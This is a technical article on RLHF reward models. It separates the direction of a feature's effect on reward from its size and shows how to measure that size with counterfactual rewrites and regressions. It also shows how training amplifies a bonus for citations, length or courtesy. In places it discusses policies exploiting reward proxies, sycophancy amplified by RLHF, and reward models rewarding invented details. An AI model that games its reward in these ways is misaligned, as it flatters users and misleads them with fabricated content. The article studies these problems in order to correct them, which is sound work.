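# Endorsing the direction but not the size of a feature's influence on reward

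## What it means to accept a feature's direction but not its size

A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which developers use to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses more often and low-scoring ones less often. The score depends on many features of the response, which are properties a person could describe, such as its length, its politeness or whether it cites sources. Each feature has a direction (whether more of it raises or lowers the score) and a size (how much the score changes when only that feature changes). Developers can agree with the direction and still object to the size. For example, they may want polite answers to score higher than curt ones, but find that politeness adds so many points that a polite wrong answer scores almost as high as a blunt correct one.

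### From comparisons to a score

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

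In the middle step, labellers see a prompt with two responses, A and B, and pick the better one. Somehow a score has to come out of those choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which puts the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives about 62%, and a lead of 1.0 gives about 73%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

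Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter in this formula, because adding 3 to every score changes no probability. The size of a feature's influence is therefore always a difference between two scores. A designer can't tell from a response's total of 4.2 alone how much its citations contributed.

Nobody chooses the size of a feature's influence, either. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, observe that the reason for a given preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it. Labellers record which answer won. Training then assigns reward to whatever properties of the winning answers help predict those choices, which is how a figure such as "half a point for citing sources" arises.

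The final step of RLHF has its own vocabulary. Researchers call the language model in training the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards what scored well. Since the score only stands in for what the designers want, this can go too far: Lambert describes runs in which the score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. Most implementations as of 2026 therefore include a KL penalty, a charge for departing from the starting point. The policy π, which begins as the model π₀, is trained to maximise

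average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence on the right measures how far the policy has drifted. It is the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability has changed, averaged over the responses the policy now generates. The coefficient β sets the penalty for drifting, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

The policy that strikes the best balance has a simple form, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses in its analysis of faulty rewards. Take each response's starting probability, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. For any two responses to the same prompt the rescaling cancels out:

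π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

The sign of the score difference determines which response gains, and its size determines by how much. Because the difference is in an exponent, even a modest excess in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour.

### Three complaints that call for different repairs

Designers who dislike a feature's influence may mean that the feature should not count at all. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on a dataset with responses from 21 different chat models, and found that the scores tracked the stylistic habits of particular chat models. Those habits correlated with human preference in the data, but a designer is unlikely to want a response to score higher for sounding like one product rather than another, so the right size for this influence is zero.

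A different complaint is that the feature counts in the wrong direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took answers to test questions and put an expression of doubt in front of some of them. Admitting doubt should raise a wrong answer's score, but all five reward models they examined favoured the wrong answer without the doubt. Shrinking that influence to zero would be an improvement but not enough, because the designers want the sign to change.

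Someone can object to the size of a feature's influence on reward while accepting its sign. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, called this problem misweighting, where the reward used in training and the true reward contain the same desiderata but differ on their relative importance. In their traffic control example, a planner cares about commute times and also about acceleration, since hard acceleration burns fuel. A reward that includes both but gives acceleration too little weight will let emissions rise. They distinguished misweighting from rewards that substitute another measure for the same concept, such as average speed for commute time, and from rewards that measure the right thing in too few places, such as only on highways. Pan and colleagues studied handwritten formulas, in which the weights are explicit. A learned reward model has no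 explicit weight for such a feature, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing the scores of responses that differ in the feature.

A feature's influence on reward can be too small as well as too large. At the extreme, a feature that ought to matter has no influence at all. Verhoeven and colleagues list this as a known failing of reward models, along with giving surface features too much influence.

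### Politeness, citations and thoroughness

The first example is politeness, which is closely related to warmth. Lambert notes that preference data can overweight being supportive or confident relative to being accurate, but it would be odd to conclude that a supportive tone should earn nothing. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ask when warmth is appropriate and when it gets in the way of the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from minimal to extreme warmth, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell steadily from 0.915 to 0.846. Warm instructions also improved its ratings on a counselling test. However, one detailed warm prompt raised the mathematics score of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.390 to 0.646, probably because the detail helped it to reason. These figures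 make it plausible that politeness can earn too many points, but they don't show how many it should earn, because Shi and colleagues varied instructions here and not a reward.

Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 cases in which researchers had chosen between two AI-written answers to a scientific question, and asked four language models to judge the same pairs. They measured citation diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources. For each standard deviation by which one answer led on diversity, the human judges were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. For the language models the figure ranged from 5.2 to 7.5 points, and it was 7.0 for the only one trained specifically as a reward model. The effect had the same direction for people and models, but was about three or four times as large for the models. On a second dataset the effect was larger for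 people, at 11.7 points, than for the two language models that showed a clear effect, at 7.8 and 8.8. That dataset has only 169 comparisons, and all of these estimates are correlations, so the reversal may not mean much. Still, it shows that a feature's influence on the score could be too small as easily as too large.

The direction needs care too, because "citations" covers more than one feature. The researchers in the larger dataset liked diverse citations but were 3.5 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation by which its total number of citations exceeded its rival's. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for members of the public comparing chatbots that search the web, among whom more citations went with more wins. Citations unrelated to the claim they were attached to helped almost as much as citations that supported it, with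 coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. A designer would want irrelevant citations to earn nothing and supporting ones to earn something, though perhaps not that much.

Thoroughness is harder to assess because researchers usually measure length instead. Many have treated the influence of length simply as an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove this influence, concedes that people often rate a full explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, so a correlation of exactly zero between length and score may be the wrong target. Bu, Huo and colleagues go further in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, arguing that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they neglected the "legitimate influence" of length.

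Fein and colleagues found that a correction for length bias can overshoot. They took correct answers to mathematics problems and had a language model pad them from about 171 words on average to about 477. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward verbosity, scored them lower, and even rated short wrong answers above long right ones. How much length should count also seems to depend on the question. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected, length had less than half as strong an influence when the user wanted a simple fact looked up.

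### An invented example: citations at half the price of an error

In a hypothetical example, the designers of an assistant that answers factual questions examine the reward model used to train it. They find that adding sources to an answer raises its score by 0.5 and correcting one factual error raises it by 1.0, with everything else unchanged in each case. Adding sources therefore makes up for half the score an answer loses by getting one fact wrong.

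The designers want citations to count because readers can check a claim that comes with a source. They would accept a bonus between 0.02, which does little more than break ties, and 0.15, which is worth roughly a seventh of an error. The actual bonus is 0.5, more than three times the most they would accept.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their acceptable range means that an answer with sources should beat an otherwise identical answer without them between 50.5% and 53.7% of the time. It currently wins 62% of the time. If the answer with sources also contains an error that lowers its score by 1.0, the accurate answer without sources still scores 0.5 higher, so a designer who checked only which answer ranked higher would notice nothing wrong. But if the error lowered the score by only 0.4, the answer with the error would rank higher.

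A list of approved features cannot express the limits these designers want on the size of a bonus. If the list has "citing sources: yes", it allows a bonus of 0.05, 0.5 or 5. If it has "citing sources: no", the bonus must be zero, which is below the designers' lower limit. Adding a column for direction does not help, since the direction was never in dispute. Splitting the feature more finely might remove part of the excess, because the designers could approve supporting citations and reject irrelevant ones, but they would still have to limit the size of the bonus for supporting citations.

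A complaint about the size of a feature's influence could be treated as a complaint about irrelevance, since the excess should not count. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* divides a reward this way, into a part that reflects true acceptability and a spurious part. But somebody must first decide how large the bonus should be. If the proper bonus is 0.15, then 0.35 of the 0.5 is spurious; if it is 0.02, then 0.48 is spurious. The reward model provides no basis for choosing between these figures.

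The designers' limits also depend on the scale of the scores. If every score and β doubled, training would lead to the same policy, but the citation bonus would be 1.0 and correcting an error would be worth 2.0. The bonus would still be worth half a correction. Limits of 0.02 and 0.15 make sense only while correcting an error is worth 1.0. Designers who want limits that still work when the scale changes have to state them relative to something else they care about.

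There are four views on who or what should set the right size. The first is that no number is needed, because designers should decide whether a feature is legitimate and then either approve its influence or remove it. The second uses people as the standard. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) hold that a reward model should favour a feature about as often as human judges do. The third is that designers should set the limits themselves, as the invented company did, and take responsibility for them. The fourth is that no figure inside a reward model can be judged too large or too small until people have seen how a policy trained on that model behaves.

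## Measuring how much a feature moves the score

The designers in the invented example learned that adding sources raises an answer's score by 0.5. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without sources can give a badly wrong figure for this effect, because answers with sources tend to differ from the rest in other ways too. For example, they may be longer or more accurate. Suppose a reward model added nothing for sources but subtracted 1.0 for each factual error, and answers with sources contained 0.5 fewer errors on average. The comparison would show a gap of 0.5, and the designers would try to shrink a bonus that doesn't exist.

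### Rewriting each response twice

What the designers want to know is how an answer's score would change if it gained or lost its sources and stayed the same in every other respect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, take their definition of this from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the average treatment effect is

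ATE = average of [ r(response with the feature) − r(same response without it) ],

where the average runs over the audit responses, the fixed set on which the designers examine the reward model. Only one of the two versions exists in the data, so somebody has to produce the other. Reber and colleagues gave this job to GPT-4o, with instructions such as to make an answer longer and change nothing else. The result is a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in one feature.

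Language models asked to change one feature of a text tend to change others too. They correct spelling, drop stray formatting and move the text towards their own slightly formal style, and any of this can affect the score. The blog post *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models* describes a measurement in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote 200 responses, once each, to fit various principles, such as telling the truth. The scores generally rose. The post notes that a model already trained to suit human preferences is likely to write text that scores well, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with the principles.

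Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting each answer twice. If an answer has sources, the rewriter removes them to make version A, then adds sources to A to make version B. The estimate is r(B) − r(A), which doesn't use the original answer's score, so both versions being compared have the rewriter's spelling and style. If an answer has no sources, the rewriter adds them first and then removes them.

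One of their film reviews shows how much this can matter. The feature was a trivial one, whether the text begins with a vowel. The review opened with "Imagine", was full of typing errors, and scored 0.064 on a reward model called ArmoRM. GPT-4o replaced "Imagine" with "Picture" but also fixed the typing errors, and the score rose to 0.096. Changing the opening back to "Imagine" gave 0.095. Starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 0.032, half the review's original score, if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but comparing the two rewrites gives a drop of 0.001.

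The cancellation depends on two assumptions. Reber and colleagues divide a response into the feature of interest W, the properties that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic (Z), and the properties that it may alter by accident, such as wording and punctuation (ξ). They assume that for any given prompt the score is a sum,

r = a(W, Z) + b(ξ),

so that an accidental change is worth the same number of points whatever the topic and whether or not the feature is present. They also assume that every rewrite draws its ξ at random from the same distribution, whatever text it started from and whichever way it changed the feature. On average, then,

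r(B) − r(A) = [a(1, Z) + b̄] − [a(0, Z) + b̄] = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z),

where b̄ is the average number of points that the rewriter's style contributes. With a single rewrite, one of the two b̄ terms would be the contribution of the original's own style, and the difference between the styles would stay in the estimate. Given both assumptions and a bounded score, Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average and that its error shrinks as the number of responses grows.

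Either assumption can fail. Typing errors might lower the score more in a legal answer than in a chatty one, or a request to lengthen an answer might introduce bullet points when a request to shorten it wouldn't. A worse problem is that the first rewrite can destroy something the second cannot restore. One response in Reber and colleagues' data, a summary of treatments for anxiety, scored 0.164. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o cut it down to "There are pills and talking" (0.047). Asked to make that more helpful, it produced a polite request for more details (0.040). Taken at face value, the two rewrites suggest that helpfulness slightly lowers the score. The rewriter never saw the user's prompt, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem for features like helpfulness. Citations seem vulnerable too, since a language model asked to restore sources it can no longer see may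 invent some.

For some features, a fixed rule can replace the rewriter. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote eight procedures that each remove one habit, such as disclaimers or a concluding summary, and leave the rest of the text word for word. This avoids the problem of the rewriter's style, but it only measures the effect of removing a feature, and only works for features that a rule can find. *VoirDire* (2026), which applies rewrites by a language model to language models acting as judges, offers a practical standard for such rewrites, which is that their errors should be small next to the effect of the intended change. Designers therefore need much cleaner rewrites to confirm a bonus of 0.02 than one of 0.5.

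Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They treated DistilBERT, a small model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, as a reward model. Length should hardly affect its score. They then assembled sets of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly linked, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The simple comparison of averages gave a large effect of length in the linked sets, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In a similar test on 5,148 responses, they linked helpfulness to complexity and scored the responses with ArmoRM. The simple estimate of helpfulness's effect rose as the link grew stronger, although the reward model had not changed, and the double-rewrite estimate moved much less.

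These are good reasons to distrust the simple comparison. They are weaker evidence about size, because neither of Reber and colleagues' tests had a known true effect clearly above zero. Nobody has shown, using a known effect of 0.5, that the method would return 0.5 rather than 0.4.

The method changed some conclusions about published reward models. The simple comparison had overstated the influence of length in one called FsfairX. Another, OffsetBias, was designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases. It removed the remaining length effect but penalized complex responses. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice came to about $60. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the same protocol to build the pairs for their comparison with human judges.

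Adding a feature can change the score by a different amount than removing it, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. The ATE is their average, weighted by how many audit responses start with the feature and how many start without it. Suppose three quarters of the audit responses have no sources and would gain 0.6 from adding them, while the other quarter have sources and would lose only 0.2 without them. The ATE is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, which doesn't match the effect in either group. If the policy seldom cites sources at the start of training, 0.6 is probably the more useful number, because training would reward adding them.

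### Fitting many features at once

The double rewrite measures one feature at a time. A regression can estimate the influence of dozens together, from responses that already exist. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a reward model's linear reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the best linear fit to its scores. The designers record the features φ₁, …, φ_K of each audit response, such as its number of sources, its word count and its number of polite phrases. They then look for the coefficients g₁, …, g_K that bring

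g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + g_Kφ_K

as close as possible to the score, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. The solution is

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr],

where Φ is the column of features and E is an average over the audit responses. The inverted matrix accounts for overlap between features. If long answers also tend to cite more, it keeps the fit from counting the same points once for length and again for sources.

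An earlier example is *SEAL* (2024), which regresses scores on 19 features that GPT-4 had marked as present or absent. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the aims of training, and the other 17 were possible distractions. Each coefficient estimates how many points a response gains from one feature with the others held constant. Unlike pairs of rewrites, the regression gives designers a side-by-side list of influences and the part of the score that no combination of the listed features accounts for.

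However, the fit holds constant only the listed features. With a single yes-or-no feature and a constant term, the coefficient equals the difference between averages that misled the designers at the start of this section. Each added feature removes one possible source of confusion, but anything missing from the list can still distort the result. Lamparth and colleagues therefore describe linear reliance as a measure of association, not cause.

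Regressions on human votes show how much the list of features can matter. *SciArena* (2025), the source of the researchers' votes that Hou and colleagues later analysed, reports a small positive coefficient, 0.039, for the number of citations. Hou and colleagues found a negative one, but they had added citation diversity as a separate feature and kept only the pairs in which both answers cited something. Either choice could account for the change of sign.

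Linear reliance also depends on which responses the designers examine, even if neither the list nor the reward model changes. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for sources and subtracts 1.0 for each error. If the audit responses with sources have 0.3 fewer errors on average than those without, a fit that omits errors gives sources a coefficient of 0.8. If the policy later learns to attach sources to careless answers, so that answers with sources have 0.3 more errors, the coefficient drops to 0.2. Good counterfactual pairs would give 0.5 in both cases. But if sources raise the score more in some answers than in others, the average effect measured with these pairs will still vary with the mix of audit responses.

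Wang and colleagues observed a shift of this kind when they asked language models about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. They used a fixed Llama-based reward model to score a Qwen model's answers before and after training the Qwen model against it. Before training, answers with invented details scored the same on average as answers that admitted uncertainty. After training, answers with invented details scored 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations lower than the others, most of which now deflected the question.

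### Four units for the same bonus

So far the bonus for sources has been 0.5 raw score points, the unit a reward model outputs. Raw points are hard to compare between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the inside of reward models, includes a measurement that adds varying amounts of a concept, such as agreement or verbosity, to a model's internal activations and records how steeply the score changes. For five concepts, the slopes were between 0.77 and 1.00 on a reward model called Skywork, while none was larger than 0.008 on another called ArmoRM. Scale may explain some of that gap, since ArmoRM's scores in Reber and colleagues' examples are all between about 0.01 and 0.19. It doesn't explain all of it, because the concepts also lined up less closely with the internal direction that determines the score in ArmoRM than in Skywork, and that measure does not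 depend on scale.

A common remedy is to divide the effect by the standard deviation of the scores, as Reber and colleagues do when they compare reward models. If the scores of the audit responses have a standard deviation of 2.0, the bonus for sources is 0.25 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues used one shared reference set of responses for all their reward models and reported that, on answers from two models, a Qwen-based reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. But this unit depends on the reference set. On a more uniform set of answers, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same bonus would be 0.5 standard deviations.

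Preference probability is easier to explain to someone outside the field and to compare with people's choices. In this unit, the bonus of 0.5 gives an answer a 62% chance of beating an otherwise equal one, a gain of 12 percentage points over an even chance. The gain depends on how the answers differ in other ways. If the answer with sources would trail by 3.0 points without them, the bonus raises its chance of winning from 4.7% to 7.6%, a gain of about 3 percentage points. The bonus always multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^0.5, or about 1.65.

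The remaining unit is an exchange rate, which *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as how much of one outcome an agent would give up for another. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) applies the idea to AI shopping agents by fitting a statistical model to their choices, then calculating how much a seller could raise a product's price before cancelling out the advantage of, say, an "Overall Pick" tag. For the designers of the question-answering assistant, the natural unit is a factual error, and the bonus for sources is worth half an error.

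Exchange rates become unstable when the feature in the denominator has little influence. If correcting an error raised the score by only 0.05, the same sources would count as much as correcting ten errors, but the more urgent problem would be that the reward model gives errors so little weight. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* reports medians of its estimated rates for a related reason. Rates have no upper limit, so a few extreme values would distort an average.

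### What happens when every score doubles

Multiplying every score by the same positive number c leaves every ranking unchanged. The policy that training aims for does change, however, if β stays the same, because the exponent in its formula becomes

c × (r(A) − r(B)) / β = (r(A) − r(B)) / (β / c),

so multiplying the scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Doubling every score is equivalent to halving the penalty for drifting.

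Suppose β is 0.25 and the policy starts out equally likely to write a certain answer with or without sources. If including sources adds 0.5 to the score, the version with sources ends up e^2 (about 7) times as likely as the other. If every score doubles, it ends up e^4 (about 55) times as likely. Lamparth and colleagues conclude more generally that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies. Both models would get the same result on a test that only counts correct rankings.

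| Unit | Bonus for sources | After every score doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score points | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviations (assuming one is 2.0 points at first) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Preference probability, otherwise equal responses | 62% | 73% |
| Exchange rate against factual errors | half an error | half an error |

A raw figure of 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted without the scale of the other scores and the value of β. The exchange rate stays the same after the doubling, but the designers can use it only to predict how training will trade sources against errors. How strongly training will push for either still depends on the score differences divided by β.

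Rescaling can also happen by accident. Lamparth and colleagues show that subtracting one feature's contribution from a reward usually changes the typical magnitude of the scores. If a correction for length reduced that magnitude from 2.0 to 1.6, training on the corrected scores would be equivalent to restoring the old magnitude and raising β by a quarter. The policy might then become more restrained in general, and someone who looked only at its shorter answers could attribute the whole change to the length correction. The magnitude can also increase if the feature's contribution had been offsetting those of correlated features.

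### What a single average hides

If five sources add a total of 0.5, the first might add 0.30 and the next four 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, in which case the policy would gain little from a sixth. Or each source might add 0.10, with no sign of levelling off. Ten sources would then add 1.0, enough to offset a whole factual error. To tell which is happening, the designers need a response curve, which they can draw by scoring the same answer with no sources, one source, two sources and so on. Reber and colleagues' method treats every feature as present or absent and handles length by setting a threshold, so on its own it gives one step of such a curve.

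The evidence on the shape of these curves is mixed. The curves for Skywork in *reward-lens* were almost perfectly straight, but they come from adjusting the model's internal activations, not from real text, so they don't show whether a tenth citation raises the score as much as the first. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trains a small network to predict the score from length alone, so that the correction can follow a curved relationship. Fein and colleagues' correction for a reward model's treatment of length was less than 10% of the reward for shorter responses and up to 20% for long ones. Wang and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale, which assumes that going from 100 words to 200 has the same effect as going from 400 to 800.

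The size of a feature's influence may also differ by type of prompt. Hou and colleagues allowed for this by fitting separate slopes for six types of question and 25 subjects. The size can also differ considerably between settings. Miroyan and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations in their votes from the public, about five times the 0.039 that *SciArena* reports for researchers. The coefficients for length were 0.33 and 0.141, respectively. A reward model trained on a mixture of such votes could easily end up with an average that suits neither group.

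An average over many prompts can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction for length on five reward models. When they pooled the responses to all the prompts in a standard test set, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared responses to the same prompt, longer ones now tended to score lower on all four of the most advanced models, and on three of those the correlation was stronger than it had been before the correction. The pooled figure combines differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts, some of which attract answers that are both longer and higher-scoring. Training responds only to differences between answers to the same prompt, so a designer who relied on the pooled figure would have missed the new penalty on length.

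## Whether the size matters once the direction is right

Measuring a feature's influence takes a lot of care, and designers might ask whether it is worth the effort. If accuracy, sources and courtesy all raise the score, as they should, the exact number of points each one adds may make little difference. Psychologists reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s about formulas that predict an outcome by adding up several pieces of evidence.

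### The case for getting the signs right and stopping there

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how much the weights in a linear formula matter. A university might, for example, predict how a graduate student will do by adding together a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college, each multiplied by a weight. Regression fits the weights to data on past students. Dawes compared it with two cruder methods, equal weights and random weights whose signs were set by common sense. The figures for random weights are averages over 10,000 draws per task. All the figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

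| Outcome | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

For grades and faculty ratings, equal weights did better than fitted weights on new cases, and even random weights were competitive. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes's rule of thumb is that they need 15 to 20 observations per variable to beat equal weights. Fitted weights kept a clear lead in the first row, which has 861 patients for 11 test scores, or about 78 per variable.

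Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gave a mathematical reason for the pattern. Suppose a variable's true weight is b and the formula uses a instead. With everything in standard units, the formula explains (b − a)² less of the variance than it could have. If the true weight is 0.9, any weight from 0.8 to 1.0 costs at most 0.01, or one percentage point. Wainer extended this to k uncorrelated variables whose true weights could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 with equal probability. Giving them all a weight of 0.5 costs k/48 of the variance on average, so about 6 percentage points for three variables. (Wainer printed k/96, but his integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, which doubles the figure.)

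These results require the variables to be in comparable units, which usually means dividing each by its standard deviation. A higher value of each variable must predict a better outcome whatever the values of the others, and the variables should not be negatively correlated. Wainer would also drop any variable whose proper weight is very small.

The idea has kept its appeal. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, repeats the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary that equal weights are likely to be just as accurate on new cases. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of predicting a couple's happiness from how often they have sex minus how often they argue.

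Equal weights can settle a dispute about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Dawes describes how two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them and identified three criteria, which were stopping an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. The designers of a reward model are in a similar position if they agree on what should count but not on how much.

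*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweighted training pairs to make a reward model rely less on length and formatting. The model's accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test pairs where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and fell by 14.0 points on pairs where the right answer was. Overall accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 66.4%. Someone who only wanted the model to rank that mixture of pairs could fairly conclude that the size of its preference for style made no difference.

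### Existing cases and new ones

Trying different weights did not change the grades and test scores of Dawes's students. Changing the weights in a reward can change the responses being scored, because a policy in training writes new responses and produces more of whatever earns reward.

Dawes mentions that if X and Y are uncorrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Let X be courtesy and Y be sources, both in standard units. On a fixed set of responses, the two formulas would give high scores to largely the same ones. But a policy with room for one more sentence would add a source if trained on the first formula and a courteous phrase if trained on the second. After enough training, the two policies could write quite different answers.

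In the Denver case, Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the others was worse than some rival on at least one count and better on none. Any positive weights would have picked one of those eight. A policy can write answers with more sources or more courtesy than any of the audit responses, so its choices aren't limited in this way. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about reward model corrections, which developers estimate on the audit responses rather than on what the policy later writes.

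Correlation also ignores the scale of the scores, which affects a policy unless β changes with it.

Wainer's theorem is also hard to apply here because citations should carry so little weight. The theorem covers weights that differ by no more than a factor of three, but in the invented example the designers want sources to count for at most about a seventh of a factual error. Unless answers vary far more in their sources than in their errors, Wainer would advise dropping sources from the formula, which the designers don't want either.

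An error in the size also has a different effect in training than in Wainer's setting, where the error is squared and a weight that is off by 0.1 loses a hundredth of the variance. In training, the error goes into an exponent. With β at 0.1, an extra 0.1 points for sources multiplies the odds that the policy includes them by e, or about 2.7.

### How training multiplies a bonus

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how far training on a given reward shifts a policy's behaviour. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature.

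They start from the formula for the optimal policy, in which each response has a weight of w = e^(r/β). Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient. Written with the coefficient itself, their main result is

change in the average of g = Cov(g, w) / E[w],

where g is the amount of the feature in a response, and the covariance and the average E run over the responses that the starting policy writes to a given prompt. The proof is short. Under the new policy the average of g is E[gw] / E[w]. Subtracting the old average, E[g], leaves (E[gw] − E[g]E[w]) / E[w], and the numerator is the definition of a covariance. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have a higher w.

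For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the result becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / E[w].

Here p is the share of the starting policy's responses that have the feature, w₁ is the average of w among those responses, and w₀ is the average among the rest. When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, this is close to p(1 − p) times the gap in average score, divided by β. Then the sign of the gap determines whether the policy cites more or less often, and the size of the gap relative to β determines by how much.

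Under stronger optimisation, the average gap can be misleading even about direction, because w grows so quickly that a few very high scores can dominate. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example that is easy to adapt to citations. Suppose every answer with sources scores 0.5. Of the answers without sources, 99 in 100 score 0 and one in 100, which is exceptionally clear, scores 2. On average, answers with sources score 0.48 higher. If the policy initially cites sources 20% of the time, training with β at 1 raises the rate to about 28%. With β at 0.1, the policy learns to write the exceptionally clear answer almost every time, and citations almost disappear.

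### From one answer in five to nearly all of them

A simpler case shows how much the size of the bonus can matter. Suppose the policy initially includes sources in 20% of its answers, β is 0.1, and answers with and without sources have the same distribution of scores before the bonus is added. Under the optimal policy, the odds of including sources are then the initial odds multiplied by e^(bonus/β).

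The starting odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A bonus of 0.5 multiplies them by e^5, or about 148, which gives odds of 37 to 1, so the policy includes sources in about 97% of its answers. A bonus of 0.15, which also has the right sign and is the most the designers would accept, multiplies the starting odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and raises the rate to about 53%.

The designers can also use this calculation to find the largest bonus that keeps the rate at or below 40%. The odds can rise to at most 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667, which is 2.67 times the starting odds, so the bonus can be at most 0.1 × ln(2.67), or about 0.098. Their upper limit of 0.15 would be too high, even though it seemed modest as a fraction of an error.

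The table repeats the calculation for other values of β, with the same starting rate of 20%.

| Bonus for sources | Citation rate at β = 0.5 | Citation rate at β = 0.1 | Citation rate at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.098 | 23% | 40% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 53% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The smallest of these values is realistic. Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02 in one training run, although their scores were on a different scale from the invented ones. At that setting, even the smallest bonus the designers would want doubles the citation rate.

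These are the rates the policy would reach if training found the exact optimum for the given reward and β. Shapira and colleagues point out that real training only approximates this optimum, because the policy has limited capacity and developers stop after a limited number of steps. A particular run may therefore end at different rates.

### Why cheap features grow most

Two features can be worth the same number of points and still grow by very different amounts, because the KL penalty is larger for some changes than for others. Raising the share of answers with citations from 20% to 97% raises the average score by about 0.39 points. Because the policy already included citations in one answer in five, the KL divergence is only about 1.45, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.15 points.

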